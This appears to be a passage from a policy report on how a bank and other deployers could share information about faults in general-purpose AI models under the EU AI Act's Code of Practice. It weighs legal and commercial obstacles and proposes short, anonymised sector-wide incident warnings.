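The firm can promise this only if the model company cooperates. The Code encourages signatories to work with downstream firms and mentions agreements to share information about risk, but it does not give the bank a right to one. The detailed Model Report goes to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information under Article 78 of the AI Act and so cannot simply forward the report to the bank.

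Companies have other reasons to stay silent. An incident record may contain customers' personal data, which the bank needs a legal basis to share. Lawyers may fear that a description of the fault will become evidence in a lawsuit. Under the Code, a serious-incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant can still use the facts in it. A software firm that warns its customers may also lose them to a competitor that stays silent about the same fault.

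Sharing within a sector can avoid some of these problems. Several experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues pointed to aviation, where companies report near misses as well as accidents. One expert warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people reading them. Article 45 of DORA already gives banks in the EU a legal basis for exchanging information about cyber threats, but they would need a separate arrangement for other failures, such as a model misreading diplomas.

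A useful report could be short, giving the model and version, the type of task, what went wrong, when it began and how staff noticed. For example, "Model A, new version, reads some foreign diplomas as unfinished degrees" contains no personal data and reveals little about the bank's business. An independent body could remove the bank's name and send the warning to every member that has registered a use of the same model. Members that do not know which model their tools use could not tell whether the warning applied to them.
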